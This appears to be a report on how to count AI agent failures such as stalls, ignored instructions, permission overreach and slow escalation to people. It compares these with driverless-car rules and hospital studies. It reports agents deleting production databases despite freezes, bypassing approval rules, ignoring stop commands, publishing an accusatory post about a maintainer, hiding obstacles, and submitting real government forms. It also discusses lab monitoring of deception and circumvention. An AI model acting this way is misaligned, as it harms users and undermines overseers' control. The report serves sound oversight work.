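| **Unreported obstacle:** the agent cannot do part of the job and doesn't mention it | An error that never appears in the final report | The agent found another way to do that part |

An agent can be counted as stalled if it has made no progress for a set time and has not finished, handed over or withdrawn. Progress has to mean a change in the state of the task, such as an approved invoice or a test that now passes. If any activity counted, the agent in the payment case would never have stalled, since it was checking the same invoice all night. The time limit depends on the work. Two minutes is a long time to be stopped at a junction, but an agent compiling a large program may reasonably need an hour for one step. A company should set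 the limit for each type of task before it starts counting stalls, because otherwise it could improve its figures by raising the limit.

A stall's length should be measured from the agent's last progress. If it were measured from when someone noticed the problem, a stall that began at midnight and was noticed at 11 a.m. would appear very short.

A stall and the blocked work it causes also need separate entries, because they can have different remedies. For example, a company can set each file lock to expire if the agent hasn't made progress for ten minutes. The clerk can then use the file and get on with her work, even if the agent is still stuck.

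Unreported obstacles are the hardest of these failures to count because the run appears to have succeeded. A count based on agents' own reports of their work will miss them.

Changes in such a count can also be misleading. If an agent becomes less likely to mention a missing file, the number of obstacles it reports will fall even though just as many files are missing. A company can check for this by sampling runs that ended in "success", searching their logs for errors, and determining whether the agent resolved or disclosed each one.

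Public databases rarely record cases where an agent merely stops, so stall rates will have to come from the logs of the companies that run the agents.

### When stopping is right

Stopping may be the right thing for an agent to do. Fortune (2025) notes that driverless cars are generally programmed to stop if they are unsure. California's rules define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that reaches this condition in a traffic lane and needs a tow truck still counts as immobilised, because the definition of immobilisation does not depend on whether stopping was the right decision.

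This is harmless as long as the DMV only collects the numbers. But the new rules also allow it to restrict the size of a company's fleet or the hours in which it operates. If it based these restrictions on immobilisations alone, a company could avoid them by making its cars drive on when they ought to stop.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and its response to the power cut is meant to reduce the need for them. At the hearing in March, one of its directors said that it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". That should prevent another backlog, but it could also make the junctions more dangerous, depending on how often remote staff used to correct the cars. That figure would be more useful than the number of stops. Without it, a regulator should at least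 check whether crashes or hard braking have risen as immobilisations have fallen.

The same problem is worse for software. When the fraudulent email arrived in the payment case, the agent's best option was to stop and ask. A company that penalised every halt would encourage its agent to change the bank details instead.

A halt should count as correct if the agent had a good reason not to continue, left things so that other people could carry on, and told someone who could act. The robotaxis at the dark signals had a reason to hesitate and had asked for help, but they were standing in the road and met the second condition only if they pulled over. The payment agent also had a reason to stop and posted a message at 1 a.m., but it kept the file open and went on checking the invoice. If it had closed the file and waited, the ten hours until the clerk read the message would have counted only as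 a delay in escalation, not as a stall.

Someone still has to judge whether an agent had a good reason to stop, and a company may be tempted to count its stalls as correct stops. It should therefore publish both counts. If stalls fall by 50 and correct stops rise by 50, outsiders can at least ask what changed.

### Two measures and an example

The simplest measure is the number of stalls per thousand tasks. It shows how often the agent gets stuck, but it counts a stall that nobody noticed the same as one that held up a whole department. A second measure, blocked person-minutes, accounts for the difference by multiplying the minutes each blockage lasted by the number of people it affected.

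Suppose a company's agent handles 2,000 invoices in May. It halts 40 times, and ten of these are correct stops. Of the 30 stalls, 28 keep one person waiting for 20 minutes each. The other two lock a shared file for three hours each while six people need it:

(28 × 20 × 1) + (2 × 180 × 6) = 2,720 person-minutes

The company then changes the agent so that, after ten identical checks, it closes its files and asks a clerk for help. In June the agent handles 2,500 invoices and halts 65 times, of which 45 are correct stops. Of the 20 stalls, 19 again cost one person 20 minutes each. In the last one, the agent crashes with the shared file open, before the new rule can take effect, and eight people cannot use the file for eight hours:

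(19 × 20 × 1) + (1 × 480 × 8) = 4,220 person-minutes

| Per thousand tasks | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All halts | 20 | 26 | up 30% |
| Stalls | 15 | 8 | down 47% |
| Blocked person-minutes | 1,360 | 1,688 | up 24% |

The change worked, but the company also needs locks that expire, and only the person-minutes show this. A manager who counted all halts would conclude that the change had made the agent worse and might reverse it, while one who counted only stalls would be pleased and might never hear about the crash. A single crash accounts for most of the June figure, so the increase is of little use for predicting July.

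Person-minutes are also an upper limit on the time people lose, since someone who cannot open a file for eight hours will usually find other work. They measure inconvenience rather than danger. A 40-minute delay to an ambulance carrying two crew members and a patient comes to 120 person-minutes, the same as a two-minute delay to a bus carrying 60 people. California's separate field for blocked emergency vehicles is therefore worth copying. For a software agent, the equivalent might be a field for whether the blocked work was urgent, as a security fix or a payroll due that day would be.

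## Ignored instructions and exceeded permissions

In the payment case, the finance manager told the agent never to change a supplier's bank details, and it changed them. The agent clearly ignored an instruction, but most real cases are more ambiguous. The user may never have mentioned what the agent did, or may have given conflicting instructions, or the rule may have been in a staff handbook that the agent never received. If one person classifies all of these as ignored instructions and another includes only the clear ones, their counts won't be comparable.

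### A coding rule

A coder can settle most cases by asking four questions about the record of an event:

1. **Was there a valid instruction or limit?** It has to come from someone entitled to set it, such as the user, the company that runs the agent, or the owner of a website the agent visits.
2. **Did it reach the agent?** It should appear in what the agent received before it acted, whether as a message, a setting or a refusal from another system.
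3. **Was it still in force?** Nobody entitled to do so had withdrawn or replaced it.
4. **Did the agent act against it?** It did something the instruction ruled out, or left out something the instruction required.

If all four answers are yes, the event is an ignored instruction. In the payment case, the finance manager's rule was still in force after the fraudulent email arrived. The email was also an instruction of a sort, but a supplier has no authority over that rule.

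None of the questions is about what the agent intended. Wang and colleagues likewise based their failure modes on evidence in the source reports, not on inferred intentions. Coders also need an "unknown" option, because news stories seldom include the exact wording of an instruction.

Three US agencies published a related definition in October 2026, in voluntary guidance for developers of advanced AI. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so undermines the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause.

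Hoefer rightly points out that an agent that crosses a limit by itself is very different from one that somebody has tricked. But excluding cases where somebody tricked the agent would probably remove the Friday payments, even though fraudulent emails are presumably why the finance manager made the rule. It seems better to count the broken rule and record the attacker in a separate field.

### Disregarded, misread, exceeded or carried over

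Cases that look alike in a headline can need different remedies, so it helps to sort them further.

| Case | How a coder recognises it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction disregarded** | The wording clearly ruled out what the agent did | A technical barrier in place of a written request |
| **Instruction misread** | The wording allowed what the agent did, but its author meant something else | A question to the user before the agent acts |
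| **Action beyond the request** | No instruction ruled out the action, but the task didn't call for it | A mode in which the agent can only look and report |
| **Permission carried over** | The agent used access that someone had granted for another purpose | Access that ends with the task |

Only a disregarded instruction has four yes answers in the table. A model that breaks a clear rule may have misunderstood it, but a coder can't see that, so the table is based on the rule's wording.

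In a well-known case from July 2025, Replit's coding agent disregarded a company founder's explicit freeze on code and actions. According to Wang and colleagues, it ran destructive commands on a live system and deleted the company's production database, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent's output afterwards acknowledged both the deletion and the freeze. That acknowledgement is weak evidence of why it happened, since a language model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it describes the real cause.

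Wang and colleagues give an example of a misread instruction. A user asked Claude Cowork, an agent that can work on a person's own files, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The instruction arguably allowed deletion, since deleting files is a normal part of cleaning up, but no reasonable person would have meant those photographs.

OpenAI's Operator went beyond the journalist's request when it bought eggs. He had asked it only to find cheap ones, but he hadn't told it not to buy any, so it didn't ignore an instruction. If OpenAI had given Operator a standing rule to ask before paying, the purchase would also count as an ignored instruction. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that could only report would have responded to the same request with a list of eggs.

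A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an agent built on software called OpenClaw because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access for a bug fix at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but the engineer's access let the agent bypass that requirement. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had experienced at least one similar disruption in the preceding months, but it tightened its review requirements only after the Kiro incident.

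Kiro also disregarded an instruction if someone had told it about the two-person rule, but not if the rule existed only in the access system, which treated the agent as the engineer. A stricter prompt would be a sensible remedy only in the first case.

One event can have several of these labels. For example, a Cursor coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deleting live data. This event counts as permission carried over, and also as a disregarded instruction if the agent had instructions not to delete anything.

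### What the Carnegie Mellon counts measure

Wang and colleagues assigned "insufficient control" to 81 of their 695 incidents (12 per cent), "boundary violation" to 261 (38 per cent) and "overextension of delegated authority" to 44 (6 per cent). Their two coders agreed well on all three, with kappas of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.89.

None of these is a count of ignored instructions. The insufficient control category includes Replit's agent, but also the Alexa speaker that played music at 2 a.m., whose owner had set no rule against it. Some ignored instructions are under other headings. For example, ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even if they had turned off its memory and personalisation. Wang and colleagues classify this as behavioural drift, but ChatGPT also disregarded a setting, though the result was merely irritating.

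Whether a case counts as a boundary violation depends on what users understood they had delegated, which is different from what they told the agent. One case in this category is Snapchat's My AI, which told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The user had reason to be annoyed, but the agent had not necessarily exceeded any limit.

The three counts can also overlap, so between 261 and 386 incidents have at least one of the labels. To find out how many involved ignored instructions, someone would have to go back to the sources and ask the four questions about each incident.

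Even then, the result would be a share of publicised failures, not of the tasks that agents carried out. Boundary violations make up 38 per cent of the incidents with low-autonomy agents (170 of 453) and 38 per cent of those with high-autonomy agents (91 of 242). These equal shares do not show that autonomy makes no difference to whether agents exceed their instructions, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they do. The incidents with more autonomous agents also come mostly from later years, when the products and the press coverage were different.

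### Twenty visa applications

Companies can find events that never reach the news by searching their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search the company made in the summer of 2026, after its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

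Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result does not rule out milder cases, and on 9 October Anthropic disclosed some. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that a website had restricted, and bypassing limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Some involved US government websites, and Anthropic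 notified each agency concerned.

In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

The visa applications can reasonably be counted in several ways. There were 20 submissions, but a hospital that counts events by cause would probably record one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. A single record without dates would hide the most useful fact, that one harmless event came three months before the other 19. If someone had noticed the May application and fixed the cause, the others could have been avoided.

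This case is harder to classify. The model ignored an instruction if it was told to use only the practice copy, but it went beyond the request if it was simply asked to complete the form and happened to be given the practice copy. Anthropic's categories describe what the model did, so they don't distinguish between these two possibilities. The two categories about restricted data and the fetching tool are clearer, because a model that runs into a restriction learns of the limit even if no user mentioned it.

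An unfinished visa application is unlikely to hurt anyone, so these events may not be near misses. But a model that switches from a practice form to the real one could do far more damage if the form were for ordering medicine or moving money.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent more events of this kind during testing, so a fall in their number would not show whether the models have become better at respecting limits.

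The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little opportunity to break into real systems. The rate was far higher in a test where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking task and internet access, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, in ways that affected real people and organisations. We can't apply any of these rates to an office agent that pays invoices.

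### Monitoring inside the laboratories

A search after the fact finds old events. Continuous monitoring can produce a regular rate, and two laboratories have released some figures.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a language model checks the agents' actions and written reasoning for conduct inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's rules. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, and people review suspicious cases. AINews reports that the monitor has covered tens of millions of interactions.

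Anthropic's figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series. They appear in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety document Anthropic published about that model.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's internal coding agents | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions | Under 1% of traffic | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Deception or clear dishonesty | Under 1% of traffic | Under 0.0002% of completions |
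| Concealing uncertainty | Under 1% of traffic | No figure |
| Widening permissions through helper agents | No figure | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Transferring data without authorisation | No figure | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Most serious kinds | No scheming, sabotage or deliberate underperformance | No overtly malicious acts, long-term deception or deliberate underperformance |

Both figures are upper limits, and they have different units, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents get around restrictions a hundred times as often. A completion is one output from a model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a single task. If a task takes 100 completions and each circumvention occurs in a different task, circumventions in 0.01 per cent of completions would affect about 1 per cent of tasks. The two companies' limits could therefore describe the same behaviour.

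A low rate can also mean a lot of events. One per cent of 20 million interactions is 200,000, and the true number could be close to that upper limit or a tiny fraction of it. Under 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's agent activity is outside the monitor's coverage, but it is mainly in custom or local set-ups, where agents may well behave differently.

Rare events are hard for any monitor to count accurately. Suppose a monitor checks a million completions, of which 100 really get around a restriction. It catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. That produces about 1,090 alerts, of which only 8 per cent are real. Without human review, the company would report almost 11 times the true rate. With careful review, it would report 90 cases, close to the true 100, but would still not find the ten that the monitor missed.

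Monitoring rates also depend on what people ask agents to do. In tests where researchers supplied the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.6. These tests are useful for comparing models but are little help in estimating how often an ordinary user will lose a file. The monitoring figures give a better estimate if the user's work resembles the work the company monitored.

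### Is it just bad prompts?

A sceptic could say that all of this measures how badly people write instructions. Users are often vague, contradict themselves, and leave out things that seem obvious to them. On this view, a company with many "ignored instructions" needs to train its staff.

This is right about some events. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Claude model that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police had the task of generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Filling in a form on one of those pages was arguably within its instructions. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic found, the operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false.

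The coding rule is meant to exclude such cases from the count. If the wording allowed what the agent did, the event is a misread instruction at most. If two valid instructions conflict and nobody has said which takes priority, the coder should record a conflict. The Replit case stays in the count because no sensible reading of a freeze allows deleting the database.

If it's unclear whether the prompt or the agent was at fault, a company can rerun the task in a safe copy of the system with a clearer instruction. If the agent crossed the limit in eight of 20 runs with the old wording and none with the new, the wording was probably the main problem. If it still crosses the limit in seven, better prompts won't help much. Wang and colleagues propose a related test that varies how the agent is deployed, such as how often a person has to approve its actions, while keeping the model and task the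 same.

The rule is less useful when the limit is common sense. People don't usually think to tell an agent not to file real visa applications or throw away the family photographs. These events count as misread instructions or actions beyond the request, and coders will disagree about some of them because they have different ideas of what a task obviously includes. Calling them bad prompts isn't very helpful, because people delegate work so that they don't have to spell out every step, and an agent that needs a complete list of forbidden actions is a worse product regardless of who is to blame.

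A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task an agent may drop an early instruction to make room for later material. If the agent then acts against that instruction, the event should count as an ignored instruction even though the model no longer had the text, because the user gave the instruction clearly and never withdrew it. The record should give the lost text as the cause.

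Finally, a count of ignored instructions can penalise companies for giving clear ones. Suppose two companies each run 10,000 tasks:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an explicit limit | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ignored limits | 10 | 20 |
| Rate over all tasks | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rate over tasks with a limit | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Company B has twice as many events, but its agent is less than half as likely to ignore a limit that applies. Company A could lower its total by removing its limits. The rate therefore needs to cover only tasks in which a limit applied, and a company should publish the number of those tasks beside it.

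## Slow escalation and failed handover to people

In the payment case, the clerk read the agent's request for help ten hours after it arrived. Reading it sooner would have shortened the stall, but she might still have missed the changed bank details, because the agent never asked anyone about them. To shorten a delay, a company needs to know which part of the process took the time.

### Six times to record

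Escalation means taking a problem to someone with the authority to deal with it, and handover is the transfer of control that should follow. A full record would contain six times:

1. **Start:** the problem begins.
2. **Detection:** the agent, a monitor or a person first notices it.
3. **Alert:** a message about it goes to a responsible person.
4. **Acknowledgement:** that person responds.
5. **Control:** the agent can do no more damage, and a person decides what happens next.
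6. **Notification:** the company tells the outsiders whom the problem affects.

The payment case contains two problems that occurred at different times. Suppose the fraudulent email arrived at 10 p.m. and the agent got stuck on the invoice at 11 p.m.

| | Stuck on the invoice | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 11 p.m. | 10 p.m. |
| **Detection** | 1 a.m., by the agent | 11.10 a.m., by the clerk |
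| **Alert** | 1 a.m. | None from the agent |
| **Acknowledgement** | 11 a.m. | 11.10 a.m. |
| **Control** | 11.05 a.m., when the clerk stops the agent | 11.30 a.m., when she restores the old account number |
| **Notification** | Friday afternoon, when the company warns suppliers of late payment | 11.20 a.m., when she calls the supplier |

The clerk had to call the supplier before she could correct the record, so the steps don't always come in the same order. The ten hours between alert and acknowledgement account for most of the stall. For the bank details, nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed a problem.

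Each delay is the gap between two of these times, and different logs supply them:

| Delay | From | To | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Start | Detection | The agent's action log, which someone usually has to read backwards from the damage |
| **Raising** | Detection | Alert | Monitoring alerts and the agent's outgoing messages |
| **Acknowledgement** | Alert | Acknowledgement | The chat, telephone or ticket system |
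| **Control** | Acknowledgement | Control | The agent's last action, or the time when someone cancelled its access |
| **Notification** | Detection | Notification | Sent emails, call records and reports to regulators |

An automatic reply shouldn't count as an acknowledgement, since it shows only that the message arrived. The control delay should run until the agent's last harmful action, because an agent may continue after someone has told it to stop.

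The full escalation delay starts when someone should have raised the problem, so its length depends on the rule for when to raise problems. If the company expects its agent to ask for help after 30 minutes without progress, the agent should have posted its message at 11.30 p.m. The full delay is then 11 hours and 35 minutes, and the agent caused an hour and a half of it.

### Response times for driverless cars

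California has set limits on some of these delays. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to companies whose cars run with no human operator on board. They must keep a telephone line for emergency officials, and a remote operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a nearby official reach an operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

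Officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This deadline applies only to issuing the instruction, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes it as a duty to clear vehicles within two minutes. The California DMV revised its draft wording to match the statute after commenters complained that the draft went further. Cars already inside the area must leave, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't, but the law sets no deadline for them to do so.

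An operator who answers in 20 seconds and then takes 40 minutes to get the car out of the way has met the 30-second standard. The standard is useful because a firefighter who can't reach anyone can't begin to solve the problem, but the firefighter cares most about how soon the car moves.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), made a related objection in a letter to the DMV two days before the December power cut. It said the draft rules relied on companies to certify that they met the 30-second standard and collected no data on whether they did. The agency wanted monthly figures for calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes, and for those that took longer. A company with a poor or worsening record might then have to improve before it could add cars or expand to new areas.

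In the letter, SFMTA also asked for a limit on how long a company's staff may take to reach a stuck car. The city's dispatchers and emergency crews had waited up to 90 minutes, sometimes while several cars were obstructing an emergency operation. SFMTA argued that without a limit, companies could leave police and firefighters to act as "valets" for their cars.

The final rules kept the certification system. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a company's safety case, its structured argument that the cars are safe enough, to describe response times for remote assistance and the average and maximum latency between car and assistant. Latency here is the delay in the data connection, which may be short even if there are far too few assistants. Because the safety case is part of a permit application, it is a poor source for how long officials waited on a particular night. When California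 DMV announced the rules, its list of required data did not include response times.

This seems like a mistake because a company that runs a staffed telephone line can easily log when each call arrives and when someone answers it. The figures would be noisy for a small fleet with few emergency calls, but that is a reason to interpret them carefully.

SFMTA's letter also describes a handover that was incomplete because nobody at the scene could tell who had control. Firefighters treating people at an overturned vehicle found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up nearby. They couldn't quickly confirm from outside that the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. A remote operator may know that a car is immobilised, but the handover isn't much use to firefighters until they know it too. An earlier draft of the rules had required cars to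 show on the outside when they would remain stopped, but the DMV removed that requirement after industry objections.

KTVU reports that companies must give the DMV details of incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases that the authorities mark for priority review. These deadlines presumably apply to incidents that lead to a police notice, since companies can report stalls monthly or quarterly.

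### Late calls in hospitals

Hospitals have measured slow escalation for much longer. Many have a rapid-response team, a small group of intensive-care staff whom ward staff can call when a patient's pulse, breathing or other vital signs cross a set limit. Doctors call the part of this system that covers detecting the problem and calling the team the "afferent limb", after the nerves that carry signals towards the brain. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* defines afferent limb failure as a failure to call the team when a patient meets the criteria. Staff may call late or not at all, and the failure can occur in detecting the problem, recording it or acting on it.

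*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) studied 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital. *Afferent limb failure revisited* (Tirkkonen, Skrifvars and colleagues, 2020) covered 5,568 patients in one Australian and two Finnish hospitals, and *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,214 patients in Bern.

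| | What they counted | Share of patients or calls | Link with death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barbosa and colleagues** | A call more than 15 minutes after the patient met the criteria | 22% | 54% died in hospital after late calls and 51% after others, a difference that could easily be chance |
| **Tirkkonen and colleagues** | Failure to call at some point in the previous four hours | 17% | 71% higher odds of death if the delay involved breathing problems; no clear link for other delays |
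| **Bachmann and colleagues** | Any abnormal reading in the 24 hours before the call | 50% | 3% higher odds of death within 30 days for each hour of delay |

The Bern figure is probably higher mainly because it includes any earlier abnormal reading, however soon the call followed. The difference does not show that staff in Bern are three times as slow as those in Finland and Australia. Companies will have the same difficulty comparing their figures if they use different rules for when an agent should ask for help.

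If the odds of death rise by 3 per cent with each hour of delay, they rise by about 34 per cent over ten hours, which would take a patient's risk from 22 per cent to about 27 per cent. This assumes that the delay itself does the harm, which these observational studies can't establish. For example, staff may be slower to call for help for patients whose treatment the doctors have already decided to limit, and those patients are more likely to die anyway.

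The result for breathing problems suggests that the harm from a delay depends heavily on what is wrong. A company should therefore track delays separately for, say, suspicious changes of bank details and questions about invoice formats. A single average could improve because people answered the format questions faster, even if they took as long as before to respond to the suspicious changes.

All three studies began with patients for whom someone eventually called the team. Barbosa and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff never called it for 30 to 78 per cent of patients who met the criteria. That is a far larger problem than a fifth of calls being late. A log of calls would not show the missing ones, so researchers had to start from patients' vital signs and check whether a call followed. A company that searches its agent's logs for triggers can likewise check whether each problem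 it finds led to an alert.

Hospitals recognise this delay, but not all of them measure it. Haegdorens, Edwards and colleagues (2023) surveyed 109 hospitals for *The third Medical Emergency Teams* and found that only 40 to 47 per cent measured how promptly staff responded to deteriorating patients. The true share is probably lower, because the survey recruited through specialist societies and so may have attracted the keenest hospitals.

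### When people can't take over

Two of Wang and colleagues' failure modes concern the last steps of this process. They classified 60 of their 695 incidents as "no timely intervention", meaning people saw the failure too late to stop it, and 54 of those involved high-autonomy agents. They classified 42 as "intervention or handoff failure", meaning an attempt to regain control didn't work, and 17 of those involved high-autonomy agents.

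People had no time to intervene in 22 per cent of the incidents with high-autonomy agents, compared with about 1 per cent of the other incidents. Some of this difference follows from the definition of autonomy, since people have fewer chances to step in when an agent does more between points of human involvement.

The clerk who read her messages at 11 doesn't clearly fit either category. She had plenty of time to act before Friday's payments went out, and she regained control as soon as she tried. These counts may therefore include very little slow escalation that eventually succeeds, even if it is the most common kind.

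**No time to act.** A Cursor agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, this happened on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command to its hosting provider, Railway, did all the damage in nine seconds. An operator who met California's 30-second standard would have answered 21 seconds after the deletion finished.

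PocketOS needed either an approval step before the deletion or a provider that kept deleted data for a while, because a faster human response would not have solved the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap at a financial services firm, where someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. No one had to approve the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had left.

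It would also be useful to record how long people had to intervene, from the first visible sign of trouble until the action took effect. If a company's staff usually acknowledge alerts in four minutes, any action that takes effect sooner needs prior approval or a reliable way to undo it.

The PocketOS case also shows why a record needs updating after people regain control. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an OECD monitor entry dated three days after the event, describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company eventually recovered its data, but cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account, which may not be reliable.

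**A stop command may not work.** In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages instead. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop by instant message while it carried on. Fortune (2026) quotes her as writing that she "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ended the process.

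Dataconomy reports that the size of the inbox had triggered a process that removed Yue's instruction to confirm first. That explains why the agent started without confirming, but the handover was slow because the only control that worked was on a computer in another place. Yue noticed the problem quickly and was the responsible person, so she did not have to alert anyone or wait for an acknowledgement.

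Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that people could give an agent orders through its normal interface but could stop it only by some other route. A company can test for this before anything goes wrong by starting a long, harmless task, sending the stop command from a phone, and counting how many more actions the agent takes. If the agent takes 50 more, the company should find out what those actions could be in real use.

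An agent's actions can have consequences that continue after it stops. In a case that the AI Incident Database dates to 2018, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it, allegedly costing millions. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians already on the road, so the control delay should run until someone has also cancelled the unnecessary jobs. In the payment agent's case, the thief's account number stayed in place for another 25 minutes after the program was stopped at 11.05, and another program could have sent money to it.

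Outsiders can hear about an incident late. In July, a Claude model submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam, so it did little damage. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with several others. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Those two months include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, it needed better monitoring, and if most came after, it needed a deadline for telling people. The police have reason to object in either case, since only they could check whether an officer had acted on the tip.

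### What a median hides

Companies often summarise response times with the median, the middle value when the times are put in order. Nearly half the delays can become much longer without changing it. Suppose an agent sends 100 alerts in May and another 100 in June. In May, staff answer 88 in four minutes and 12 in half an hour. In June, they answer 88 in two minutes and four after ten hours, and never answer the other eight. The median still falls from four minutes to two.

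| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Median, answered alerts only | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95th percentile, answered alerts only | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Answered within 30 minutes, as a share of all alerts | 100% | 88% |
| Never answered | 0 | 8 |

The 95th percentile is the time within which staff answered 95 per cent of the alerts. People often use it to catch the slow cases that a median misses, but it fails here because the company left the unanswered alerts out of the calculation. Of the 92 alerts that remain in June, staff answered 88, just over 95 per cent, in two minutes. June therefore looks like the better month by both measures, although a thief could have exploited any of the 12 alerts that waited ten hours or more.

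An unanswered alert has no response time, so a spreadsheet may automatically leave it out of the calculation. The simplest remedy is to report the share of all alerts that staff answered within a set time. Percentile calculations should count an unanswered alert as having waited at least until the end of the period. The 95th percentile for June is then correctly reported as "not answered".

*Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports both response times and missed calls for a new rapid-response team at a Nigerian teaching hospital. A team member arrived after 13 minutes on average, but nobody came to 11 of the 95 calls, which the average presumably excludes. The staff who missed calls said they were busy with other patients, which suggests that the team needed more people. Reporting only the average would have hidden this apparent shortage.

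San Francisco's proposal has a small gap of this kind. SFMTA asked for the number of calls connected within each time band, the last being more than two minutes. If a firefighter gave up after waiting five minutes, the call would not be counted in any band, so the form would need another line for unanswered calls.

Leaving out incomplete records can also hide failures. Barbosa and colleagues excluded 116 of the hospital's 478 calls because the forms were incomplete. Staff may well have completed fewer forms on chaotic nights, when delays were probably longest.

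### An agent that asks too often

Having the agent ask about everything is the easiest way to make it escalate sooner, but people then stop reading the requests. Wang and colleagues note that people can come to approve requests without checking them, and that the agent may skip the approval step or inherit someone else's approval.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of which are dangerous. If it asks a clerk to approve every action, she has time to read only a quarter of the requests properly, so on average she catches one dangerous action. If it asks only about new bank details and payments above £5,000, she gets 20 requests, reads them all, and catches the three dangerous actions among them. The fourth goes through unseen, so the company still needs to check a sample of the actions that require no approval.

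These numbers are based on the assumptions that the clerk's attention is limited and that the company can guess where the danger lies. The second assumption is weaker, because an agent that asks only about a fixed list of actions will miss a new kind of fraud. Hospital experience also shows the risk of relying on fixed limits alone. In Bern, the most common reason for calling the team was "concern", which allows staff to call even if no vital sign has crossed a limit. About a third of the 951 patients in this group, roughly 320 people, went on to intensive or intermediate care, compared with 56 per cent of the others. A stricter rule would have missed some of those 320.

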